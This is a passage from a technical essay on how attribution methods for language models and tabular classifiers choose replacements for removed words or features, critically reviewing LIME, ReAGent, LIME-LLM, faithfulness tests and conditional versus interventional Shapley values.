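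One could exclude the original word from the average. For "stepping", that would leave only words to which BERT assigns very low probabilities, such as "rolling" (0.0050) and "casting" (0.0021). "A good rolling stone for director Sprecher" is odd English, so, as Pham and colleagues point out, the classifier would again be processing implausible text.

A low score for "stepping" correctly indicates that the word adds little to what the rest of the sentence already suggests. That is a fact about conditional expectations, and it doesn't show whether the classifier used the word.

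### Why did fluent text help LIME?

Pham and colleagues got a different result with LIME, which removes about half of a text's words at a time. They used BERT to fill every gap in each of LIME's 1,000 altered texts, taking only its top prediction for each gap. They compared this version with ordinary LIME in three kinds of retraining test. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained classifiers, and lower is again better.

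| How the test removes words | Share removed | Ordinary LIME (%) | LIME with BERT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes them | 10% | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Deletes them | 20% | 75.3 | 72.2 |
| Deletes them | 30% | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| Replaces them using BERT | 10% | 78.1 | 74.1 |
| Replaces them using BERT | 20% | 73.4 | 70.4 |
| Replaces them using BERT | 30% | 70.6 | 70.5 |
| Replaces them using fine-tuned BERT | 10% | 78.8 | 75.8 |
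| Replaces them using fine-tuned BERT | 20% | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| Replaces them using fine-tuned BERT | 30% | 72.2 | 68.8 |

LIME with BERT did better than ordinary LIME in all nine rows, including the three where the test deletes words and so gives BERT no advantage. The largest gap is a little suspicious, because ordinary LIME's accuracy rises from 75.3% to 77.5% as more words are removed. The retrained classifiers may have learned to use the pattern of remaining words. The other gaps are mostly about 3 or 4 points. Agreement with human highlights didn't improve, with an F1 score of 0.557 compared with 0.568 for ordinary LIME.

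Pham and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much each method damages the text. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy the original classifiers lost on the altered texts.

| Alteration | Film reviews | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete one token | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Replace one token using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Delete about half the tokens | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

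Deleting a single token lowers accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, which suggests that fluent text has little to repair, although accuracy can miss smaller shifts in the output. When half the words are missing, much more of the drop could be due to the broken text.

A word's predictability probably matters too. BERT can easily predict "hot" when "air balloons" is visible, but not when those words are also missing. LIME often removes several words at once, so BERT will restore fewer of the original words, and its replacements will more often change the text. When BERT does restore a word, LIME still records it as absent, so this version must underrate predictable words to some extent.

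The benefit for LIME is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Hase and colleagues, in which filling many gaps with generated words regularly lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Their comparison was uneven, as explained above, and it counted errors on single texts, whereas LIME fits a formula to 1,000 texts, so the effects of misleading replacements in some of them may partly cancel out.

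### ReAGent for autoregressive models

All these experiments used classifiers. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, applied fluent replacement to models that generate text. Their method explains one predicted token at a time and needs only the model's output probabilities. It starts by giving the tokens of the prompt random scores. It then

1. picks a random 30% of the tokens and replaces them with RoBERTa's predictions,
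2. measures the drop Δ in the probability of the token that the model originally predicted,
3. raises the scores of the replaced tokens by ln((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)) and lowers the scores of the others by the same amount, and
4. repeats these steps with a new random selection.

For example, a prompt might mention arriving in Tennessee and end with "I was staying in my favorite city", which the model continues with "Nashville". If replacing "Tennessee" and some other words lowers the probability of "Nashville" by 0.5, the score of each replaced token rises by 1.10 and the score of every other token falls by 1.10. An irrelevant word is replaced in only about 30% of the rounds that replace "Tennessee". Its score falls in the other 70%, so "Tennessee" gradually rises above it.

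The process stops when the original token is still among the model's top three predictions without the least important 70% of the prompt. Zhao and Shan average the results of three runs. By default, the version in Inseq, a software library for explaining text generation, keeps only the five highest-scoring tokens for this check and stops after at most 3,000 steps. The final scores are all positive and add up to 1, so ReAGent can't show that a word made the prediction less likely.

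Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and three based on attention weights. They used six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. To score an explanation, they set random entries of the token embeddings to zero, with more zeros for tokens it rated as more important, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They report the logarithm of the ratio of this score to a random explanation's score, so a result of zero is no better than random.

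ReAGent scored best in 17 of 18 averages over models or datasets. Its lead was largest on prompts like the Tennessee one, where it scored 5.40 on this version of comprehensiveness and the next best method, Integrated Gradients, scored 1.87. These prompts suit ReAGent well because the prediction depends on a single clue that RoBERTa can't easily predict from the other words. On Wikipedia biographies it led LIME by only 1.98 to 1.91, and for the larger GPT-2 model LIME was well ahead, by 5.79 to 2.93.

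It isn't clear that fluency contributed much to ReAGent's success. Zhao and Shan also tried replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, which produces nonsense. The table shows how many steps each version took and its comprehensiveness (higher is better).

| Model | Steps with RoBERTa | Steps with random tokens | Score with RoBERTa | Score with random tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
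| GPT-2, 354 million | 244 | 4,041 | 2.27 | 5.58 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 239 | 4,379 | 5.11 | 8.17 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 364 | 3,126 | 2.74 | 6.91 |
| OPT, 350 million | 108 | 3,776 | 3.14 | 3.95 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 265 | 4,291 | 4.66 | 7.51 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 259 | 4,878 | 7.49 | 9.43 |

Random tokens scored higher for all six models. On sufficiency, they scored higher for four of the six. Zhao and Shan still describe random tokens as performing poorly, apparently because they took so much longer. The extra steps alone may have improved the scores, so the table doesn't prove that random tokens are the better replacement. But it also doesn't support the idea that fluent text makes ReAGent's explanations more faithful, only that they are faster to compute with it.

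### LIME-LLM

Recent language models can write much better replacements than BERT. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the altered texts for LIME. Claude writes 20 texts in response to a single prompt. Each text has its own set of words to replace, and Claude has to copy all the other words exactly. In half of the texts, it chooses replacements that should leave the classifier's label the same. In the other half, it tries to change the label and may not use synonyms for important words, because changing "terrible" to "poor" would not change the label. LIME-LLM then fits a linear formula as LIME does, but measures how close a text is to the original by its meaning as well as its wording.

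Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers, using 50 texts from each of three datasets: film reviews, hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They compared the attributions with words that people had marked as important, and measured agreement by ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so random attributions should give about 0.5. The methods compared included LLiMe, which lets a language model paraphrase the whole text freely.

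| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three datasets, and Mihaila and colleagues report improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME. But these improvements are hard to interpret because LIME scores far below the 0.5 expected by chance on two of the datasets. Reversing LIME's rankings there would give 0.664 and 0.745, both better than LIME-LLM. One possible cause is a mix-up of classes, since attributions for the label "grammatical" would tend to rank the faulty words last. A mix-up would also explain LIME's score near 0.5 on SST-2, where half the reviews are positive and half negative.

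The lead over Integrated Gradients is more informative, but on SST-2 it is only 0.016, which is very small for a sample of 50 reviews. Integrated Gradients also has a higher area under the precision-recall curve on SST-2 and HateXplain.

All these scores measure agreement with people, but the human judgments may not be independent of language models. The main text of *LIME-LLM* describes two people labelling the test examples for SST-2 and CoLA, while an appendix describes two people checking labels drafted by an older version of Claude. That model may therefore have influenced the labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 later helped the method match.

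The design of LIME-LLM could also raise agreement with people without making the explanations more faithful. To change the label, the method deliberately targets words that seem important, such as strong sentiment words. If Claude turns "a dull plot" into "a gripping plot" when told to change the label, and into "a dull story" when told to preserve it, the linear formula will attribute the prediction to "dull". The classifier still has to respond to the change, so the score doesn't depend entirely on Claude's judgment. But the words used to change the label were partly chosen before the classifier processed anything.

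### Cost and the influence of the rewriting model

For a text of 20 tokens, the methods for classifiers need roughly the following amounts of computation.

| Method | Classifier runs | Language model runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain deletion | 21 | None |
| Input marginalization, original cutoff | 15,800 | 20 |
| Input marginalization, ten words per gap | 200 | 20 |
| LIME with BERT | 1,000 | 1,000 |
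| LIME-LLM | 20 | 1 long response |

LIME-LLM needs few runs, but Claude's response averages about 1,800 tokens, and explaining 150 texts took 58 minutes. LLiMe took 11 hours and 3,550 requests for the same texts. ReAGent repeats its procedure for every token it explains. With three runs of 108 to 364 steps per token, explaining a 100-token answer would take about 32,000 to 109,000 steps.

A rewriting model may also change more than the word in question. Mihaila and colleagues criticise LLiMe's free paraphrases because these can alter grammar, tone and vocabulary at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the classifier. Keeping the other words fixed removes much of this problem, but a new word can still change the meaning of the words around it, and several gaps filled together can form a new phrase.

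The choice of rewriting model also affects the result. Mihaila and colleagues kept the classifiers the same but replaced Claude with other models. With GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM's score on SST-2 fell from 0.681 to 0.578. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was 0.682 on SST-2 but fell from 0.598 to 0.544 on CoLA. Some models also refuse to write certain texts. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because of safety filters. Mihaila and colleagues warn that a language model's stylistic habits and demographic biases could make explanations less fair, particularly for dialects it handles poorly.

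Input marginalization can even hide a bias in the classifier if the language model has learned the associated stereotype. Suppose a program that screens job applications scores a nurse's application 0.30 if it contains "she" and 0.80 if it contains "he". If BERT assigns "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" a probability of 0.1, the weighted average score is 0.35 (all numbers are invented). The attribution of "she" is then −0.05, while the attribution of "he" in an otherwise identical application is +0.45. Swapping the pronoun changes the score by 0.50 in both cases, but an auditor who computed attributions only for women's applications could easily conclude that gender hardly mattered.

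## How can a choice of baseline be tested?

Nobody knows the correct attribution of "bad" in "not a bad film", so we can't check directly which of 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80 is right. Most tests instead remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's prediction changes. But Pham and colleagues found that such a test favours explanations that replace words in the same way as the test.

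*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* reviews some tests that avoid removing words. One is to compare two attribution methods and treat agreement as a sign that both are faithful. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tried this in 2019 and found little agreement between attention weights, gradients and leave-one-out. But disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and two baselines could agree because they have the same fault. Another test compares the explanations for a text and its translation, which only works if the model treats both languages alike.

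### Planting words that the model has to use

Researchers can create a known answer by training a model to rely on particular words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, took real datasets and added 20% more examples. Each added example was a copy of a real text with new tokens inserted at random positions, and only these tokens determined its label. There were three kinds of rule:

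- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The rules imitate shortcuts that models learn from real data. For example, sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

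Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test sets where every text contained planted tokens, BERT was at least 99.7% accurate and an LSTM, an older type of network, was at least 99.8% accurate. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, so they could not predict the label from anything else in those texts. Learning the rules lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points.

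An explanation of such a text should rank the planted tokens first. Suppose there are two of them and an attribution method ranks them first and fourth. Its precision is 0.5, because only one of its top two tokens was planted, and its rank is 4, because we have to go four tokens down the list to find both.

Bastings and colleagues tested eight versions of Integrated Gradients, covering every combination of two baselines (a zero vector or a special token such as BERT's mask token), two numbers of steps (100 or 1,000) and two outputs (probabilities or raw scores). They concluded that such details, including the baseline, can make a significant difference, and that some of the most popular configurations do poorly even with simple rules. But the results depended on the model and the task, so a baseline that works best with planted tokens in film reviews may not work best on another model or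 dataset.

Tests with planted tokens also avoid much of the difficulty of choosing a baseline. Deleting a planted "#1" restores the original review, but deleting an ordinary word often damages the text. A replacement method could therefore find every planted token and still do badly with ordinary words.

The known answer may also be wrong. Suppose the planted token indicates a positive label and the review is positive anyway. If we remove the token, the model will probably still predict "positive", so leave-one-out will give the token a low score. The test will count this as a mistake, even though the prediction didn't depend on the token. Bastings and colleagues repeated their experiments with planted tokens that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results. However, they tested gradient methods and LIME, not leave-one-out, which is the method most likely to have this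 problem.

### Training the model to expect masks

Another approach keeps the removal test but first trains the model on masked text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* does this with RoBERTa. Half of each training batch stays intact so the model remains good at the ordinary task. For each text in the other half, the training procedure picks a share between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. Hase and colleagues used four fixed shares in a similar method, but the model must handle every share for this test.

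The test then works as follows:

1. Compute the attributions and mask the top 10% of tokens.
2. Compute new attributions for the masked text and mask another 10%.
3. Continue until every token is masked, recording the model's performance at each step.
4. Compare the results with those from masking random tokens.

An attribution method passes if performance is lower than with random masking, and the area between the two curves measures the method's faithfulness. Step 2 is needed because words can be redundant. For example, the importance of "wonderful" may only become apparent after "superb" is masked.

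Across 16 datasets and 9 attribution methods, methods that mask tokens were generally more faithful than methods based on gradients, and masked training made the masking methods more faithful than before. This may be a real advantage, since masks are no longer unfamiliar to the model after this training. But the test still uses the same replacement as the methods that do well in it, and training on masks does not remove this bias.

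For the same reason, the test can't settle whether masks are a better baseline than zeros or deletion. Masks should do best because the model has learned to handle them and not the others. If the training had deleted tokens instead, deletion would probably have done best. The method still makes one baseline a reasonable choice for one model, which is useful for developers who are free to train their own.

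One of the nine methods searches directly for the masking order that damages performance most, so it is designed to do well in the test. Its score is roughly the best achievable, but it is not independent evidence that the explanation is right.

### Rewriting words until the label flips

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh wanted a test for autoregressive models that wouldn't need retraining or mask tokens in the model's input. They train an editor to restore texts with 5% to 50% of their tokens hidden, giving it each masked text and its label. During the test, they give it a different label so that it will fill the gaps with text that fits that label.

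An attribution method first ranks the tokens of a text that Gemma has classified. The top 10% are hidden, and the editor rewrites them to fit Gemma's second most likely label. If Gemma's prediction doesn't change, the process is repeated with the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. A good attribution method should need fewer rewritten tokens to change the prediction, because it ranks the tokens that most affect the prediction first. If the prediction never changes, the text is counted as 50%.

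The table gives the average percentage of tokens hidden, for 200 texts per dataset and the smallest editor. Lower is better.

| Attribution method | SST-2, fine-tuned Gemma | AG-News, fine-tuned Gemma | SST-2, instruction-tuned Gemma | AG-News, instruction-tuned Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
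| Leave-one-out with zeros | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Integrated Gradients from zeros | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Random ranking | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP are close to random in every column. For the instruction-tuned model on AG-News, no method consistently beats a random ranking.

Integrated Gradients may have failed because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps to approximate the integral, far fewer than most networks need. This is a more likely cause than the zero baseline, because leave-one-out also used zeros and did far better on SST-2.

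The way they combined scores may also have hurt Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP. Every attribution in the experiment is a token's score for the predicted label minus its score for the other label. For these two methods, but not for the methods that did well, they scaled each label's list of scores to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose two tokens score 2 and 1 for the predicted label, and 1 and 0.5 for the other. Plain subtraction gives 1 and 0.5, which ranks the first token higher. After scaling, the two lists are identical, so both differences are zero and the ranking is lost. Real lists won't be exactly proportional, but if they are nearly so, most of the remaining difference could be noise.

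The experiment therefore provides little evidence about baselines. Comparing them would require running one attribution method with several baselines while keeping everything else fixed. The test allows this, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh didn't do it.

### Do the editors agree because they are right?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's main argument for their test is that its results are consistent. For each text, they ranked the attribution methods by how many tokens had to change before the label flipped. They repeated the ranking with seven replacements (the three editors, deletion, unknown tokens, mask tokens and attention masking) and calculated the correlations between the rankings. For the fine-tuned Gemma, all seven rankings agreed well. For the instruction-tuned version, the three editors' rankings still agreed, but the correlations involving other replacements were low. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh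 think this is because the other replacements produce out-of-distribution inputs.

That may be part of the reason, given the low probability the instruction-tuned model assigned to most of those inputs. But agreement between editors doesn't show that their ranking is correct. All three learned the same task in the same way, and two are Pythia models, so they could share a bias.

The test may be biased because the editor adds information as well as removing it. If "in Paris" is hidden in "the film opens in Paris" and the editor has to make the sentence negative, it can write "the film opens badly". The label flips, although "in Paris" contributed nothing to the original prediction. An attribution method can therefore also score well by finding places where new evidence fits easily.

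The results suggest that this happens often. When the largest editor rewrote randomly ranked tokens in IMDB reviews, it flipped the instruction-tuned model's prediction in 55.5% of cases. The ranking still matters. For the fine-tuned model on SST-2, the smallest editor flipped 22.5% of predictions with a random ranking and 67.5% when tokens were ranked by the size of the gradient.

This might also explain why gradient size does so well. A gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and searching for the easiest place to flip the label is close to searching for sensitive positions. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model being tested, and that they have tried the method only on classification.

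### Which replacements do current evaluations use?

Recent evaluations of attribution methods for language models still mostly remove or corrupt tokens. The table compares the replacements used in three of these evaluations with those used by the attribution methods they test. The third evaluates HETA, which combines attention, second derivatives and the effect of masking each token (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*).

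| Evaluation | Replacement in the attribution methods | Replacement in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walker and Ewetz | End-of-sequence tokens, except in ReAGent, which uses predicted words | End-of-sequence tokens |
| *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* | An average over every token in the vocabulary for the new method, and various others for its rivals | "Replacement", with no further detail |
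| Pramanik and colleagues | Masking by "a chosen scheme" for HETA, and various others for its rivals | Zeros in random entries of the embeddings |

Walker and Ewetz replace the prompt's sentences with the end-of-sequence token, one after another, starting with the most important, and measure how quickly the probability of the original output falls. They compare five basic methods before adding their links between sentences. The method that does best in all eight combinations of model and dataset also uses the end-of-sequence token as its replacement. It scores each sentence by how much the replacement changes the model's whole distribution over next tokens.

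This looks like the bias that Pham and colleagues described, but a shared replacement can't fully explain the results. The method based on the drop in log-probability uses the same token, yet it beats ReAGent in only five of the eight combinations, mostly by small margins. Integrated Gradients also starts from that token, yet it is often among the worst. The main comparison, between each method with and without the links, is less open to this objection because both versions use the same replacement.

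*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares its new method with other methods using four measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on seven prompts and six models with fewer than two billion parameters. The new method scores best or close to best in most cases. But the paper uses few prompts and doesn't specify what replaces the removed text, so we can't tell how much of this result is due to the test.

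Pramanik and colleagues face the difficulty that results don't carry over between papers. They used a test adapted by Zhao and Shan on prompts that depend on a link between distant words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". With GPT-J, ReAGent scored 1.68, Integrated Gradients 1.87 and HETA 10.3. On similar prompts, Zhao and Shan had found that ReAGent did much better than Integrated Gradients. The models and settings weren't all the same, but someone who read only one of these papers would think the ranking was more settled than it is.

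Pramanik and colleagues also built a test that doesn't require replacing any of the input. Each of its 2,000 texts joins part of a story to a passage from a science exam, followed by a question about the science. They added up the attributions in the science passage and subtracted those in the story, assuming that a good explanation gives the story no weight. Two OpenAI models marked the tokens that support each answer, and only tokens that both marked counted as evidence.

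The published scores are hard to interpret. HETA's attributions are never negative and, according to the description, add up to 1 for each text, so the difference can't be greater than 1. But HETA's scores range from 4.25 to 5.10, so they must be on some other scale.

The assumption that the model relies on the passage can also fail. One question is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, and the answer in the passage is the leaves. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, could surely answer this without the passage. If it answers from memory, an explanation that gives the passage most of the credit is wrong but still gets a high score.

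### What if the model already knows the answer?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem undermines removal tests for large language models in general. The paper studies self-explanations, in which a model gives its own reasons for an answer, but the argument applies equally to attributions. A model may disregard the text and rely on what it learned in training. It may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment word has been removed, or answer a question when the necessary information is missing.

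If an explanation says that the answer came from certain words, and the answer stays the same without them, one possible reply is that the test has correctly shown the explanation to be unfaithful. This is right if the model never used the words. But it might have used them while they were there and relied on memory only after they were removed. One of the prompts in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* contains the statement that the Cassini space probe was launched in 1997, followed by a question about when it was launched. If we delete the year and the model still answers "1997", we know that its answer didn't depend on the year being in the prompt, but we don't know whether it used the year when it was there.

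Changing the date in the prompt can help show whether the model used the prompt or its memory. Suppose the correct date is 1997 and the prompt is changed to say 1995. If the model answers "1995", it must have used the prompt. If it still answers "1997", it either didn't use the prompt's date or detected the error, and the experiment can't distinguish between these. The test also replaces the date with a false one instead of removing it, so the resulting attribution has a different baseline.

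Another solution is to ask about things the model can't know, such as invented people or the number of apples Ana has. Walker and Ewetz's arithmetic problems are of this kind, although they come from public datasets that the models may have memorised. It also helps to measure the probability of the original answer instead of checking only whether the answer changes. A model may give "1997" a lower probability when it has to recall the date than when the input states it.

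Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that altered text can provoke behaviour unrelated to the missing information. Models sometimes refuse to answer unnatural prompts, and removing a single comma can change an output. Fluent rewriting doesn't fully solve this, because text written by one model can contain patterns that another model responds to, and a model can prefer text in its own style.

The best check here is to compare the effect of removing the tokens the explanation ranks highest with the effect of removing the same number of random tokens, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* does. If both lower the probability of the answer by 0.3, the highest-ranked tokens matter no more than random ones. The comparison is fairest if the random removals leave a similar pattern of gaps in the text.

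Outputs can also vary when the prompt stays the same, which Herrewijnen and colleagues give as another reason not to trust a single run. Some of this variation comes from sampling, which we can avoid by measuring the probability of a fixed answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that even these probabilities can shift slightly between runs, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time. Its experiments use settings that prevent this but slow computation.

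## Should the replacement depend on the words that remain?

Input marginalization fills a gap with words that fit the rest of the sentence, whereas Basu and Chakraborty filled gaps with random words from other texts. Researchers have long argued about which kind of replacement to use when computing Shapley values. Most of the argument concerns tables of data, where a feature is a column such as a person's age, and the argument is easier to follow than it is for text.

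### Two ways to average over missing features

Let x be the input we want to explain, S the set of features we keep, R the set of all the others, and X a random input from the data. The conditional expectation is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This is the model's average output for real inputs that have the same values as x in the kept features. The interventional expectation is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

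It combines the kept values with the other features of random inputs, whether or not the combination is realistic.

Suppose the features are a person's age and whether they have a driving licence, and we keep the age fixed at 15. The conditional expectation averages over real 15-year-olds, none of whom has a licence. The interventional expectation takes licence values from people of all ages, so many of the model's inputs describe 15-year-olds with licences. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) uses a similar case to illustrate impossible inputs.

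The two expectations are equal if the features are independent. Otherwise they usually give different Shapley values, and both kinds are called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but because it is hard to compute, they assumed the features were independent and approximated it with the interventional one. TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, now uses the interventional expectation by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

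### Credit for a feature the model ignores

A very small example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows what is at stake. Two features, x₁ and x₂, can each be 0 or 1. They are always equal and each value is equally likely, so the only real inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

and we want to explain its output for (1, 1). That output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two Shapley values have to add up to 0.5.

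| Features kept | Conditional expectation | Interventional expectation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when we keep just x₂. Every real input with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the conditional expectation is 1. The interventional expectation draws x₁ independently of x₂, so it stays at 0.5.

With the conditional expectation, adding x₁ or x₂ first raises the average by 0.5 and adding it second changes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. With the interventional expectation, adding x₁ raises the average by 0.5 in either order and adding x₂ changes nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.

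Janzing and colleagues explain that the conditional result is consistent with the Shapley rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, even though it seems to break it. The rule is about v, and v changes when we learn x₂. A feature can therefore have a non-zero score without appearing in the model's formula.

### Setting the inputs by hand

Janzing and colleagues think the conditional result is wrong as an account of the model. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers someone enters into a program. x₁ and x₂ may be equal in the real world because they have a common cause, but they are separate inputs to the program, and changing one doesn't change the other.

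They express this with the do-operator, which Judea Pearl introduced to distinguish doing something from observing it. A low reading on a barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. In the same way, observing x₂ = 1 tells us that x₁ is 1, while entering 1 for x₂ tells us nothing about what someone will enter for x₁. If we set the inputs in S and leave the others alone, the others keep their usual distribution, and so

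E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The right-hand side is the interventional expectation. It requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was itself the right quantity, and that people who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately were making it worse.

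This is a strong argument if the question is which inputs the program uses. However, some software mixes values from different inputs more than the argument justifies. Setting x₁ by hand breaks its link with the other features but not the links among them, so their values should all come from the same random input. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant, the joint-marginal Shapley value, that draws every missing feature separately and so produces even less realistic inputs. Analysts in its study still rated this variant the clearest.

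### What if two models differ only on impossible inputs?

Now consider a second model with the same two features:

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·x₁·(1 − x₂)

The extra term is zero for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so g equals f on every input that can occur. The conditional Shapley values are therefore 0.25 and 0.25 again. But g outputs 3 for the impossible input (1, 0), and the interventional expectation includes that input when we keep only x₁:

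v({x₁}) = (3 + 1)/2 = 2

The other three averages are the same as for f. Adding x₁ first raises the average from 0.5 to 2, and adding it second raises it from 0.5 to 1, so the Shapley value of x₁ is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0. The changes for x₂ are 0 and −1, so its Shapley value is −0.5. According to these scores, x₂ lowered the output for (1, 1), although no real input has the same x₁ and a different x₂.

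The 2 in the formula is arbitrary. If we replace it with k, the interventional values become 0.5 + k/4 and −k/4, so with k = 200 they are 50.5 and −50. No test on real data could distinguish any of these models from f.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generalize this point in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. If some expression in the features equals zero on all real data, adding multiples of it to a model doesn't change the model's output on that data. The resulting models all have the same conditional Shapley values, but their interventional values differ. Training does little to determine which of these models it produces, which is the problem Hase and colleagues raised about random seeds. Because interventional values depend on unrealistic inputs, someone can also manipulate these explanations without changing the model's behaviour on real data.

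The interventional values that Janzing and colleagues favor describe g correctly, since g does output 3 for (1, 0). But a person who asks why g gave a particular customer a score of 1 probably doesn't want an answer that depends on customers who can't exist.

### Evidence for staying on the data manifold

Frye and colleagues tested the two approaches on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the inputs, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite number. An isolation forest, a standard program for finding outliers, identified all of them. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features had the five highest scores.

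With the interventional expectation, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The conditional expectation led to far fewer errors. The interventional expectation leads to more errors because it keeps some features of a normal input and takes the rest from a random one. The two hidden numbers then differ about half the time, which makes the combination an outlier. As a result, the forest's output for "typical" values of the missing features comes largely from outliers.

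The test somewhat favours the conditional expectation because the correct answer is a fact about the data rather than the forest. Five features break a pattern that the other inputs follow, and Frye and colleagues assume that the forest detected the outlier because of this break. This is a reasonable assumption given the forest's perfect accuracy, but they didn't establish it separately.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly what conditional values measure. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those answers and computed how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest, averaged over the data.

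Frye and colleagues present this agreement as a strength, and it is one for someone studying drug use. But the same property makes ROAR a doubtful guide to a particular model. If a model is close to the best possible one, its conditional values show how well each feature predicts the label, and any other model that predicts equally well will have the same values. The values therefore can't show which of several equivalent features a particular model relies on.

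### Neither choice is free of faults

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the decision a catch-22. Interventional values require the model's outputs for inputs unlike those it was trained on. Their example is a table in which the third column is the product of the first two. If we keep the first two values and draw the third at random, it will almost never be their product.

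Conditional values require a model of how the features depend on each other. With d features there are 2^d sets to consider, each with its own distribution. The model we are explaining doesn't contain this information, so someone has to build a second model, and its mistakes end up in the explanation.

Kumar and colleagues also show that conditional values depend on which features we list. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ again and add a third column that is a copy of the first two. The program still uses only x₁, but we can now infer its value from any of the three columns. Each column gets a third of the 0.5, so the score of x₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.17. With ten identical columns it would be 0.05. The interventional value of x₁ stays at 0.5 however many copies we add.

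In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same thing with real data, the health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't an input to the model, but when they added it to the list of features to explain, it received credit under the conditional expectation, and the scores of the other features fell.

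Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model does, so the explanation should be "true to the model", which calls for interventional replacement. Conditional replacement suits a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response, who cares little about any one model and needs an explanation that is "true to the data".

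They tested both cases. For the loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default and replaced each applicant's features with the average value, starting with those that had the highest scores. The predicted risk fell much faster when the interventional values set the order. This was almost bound to happen. For a linear model with weights βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, the interventional Shapley value is

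φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

and this is exactly how much the model's score changes when xᵢ is replaced by μᵢ. The test makes the same change as the attribution method, like the deletion test that favoured plain deletion.

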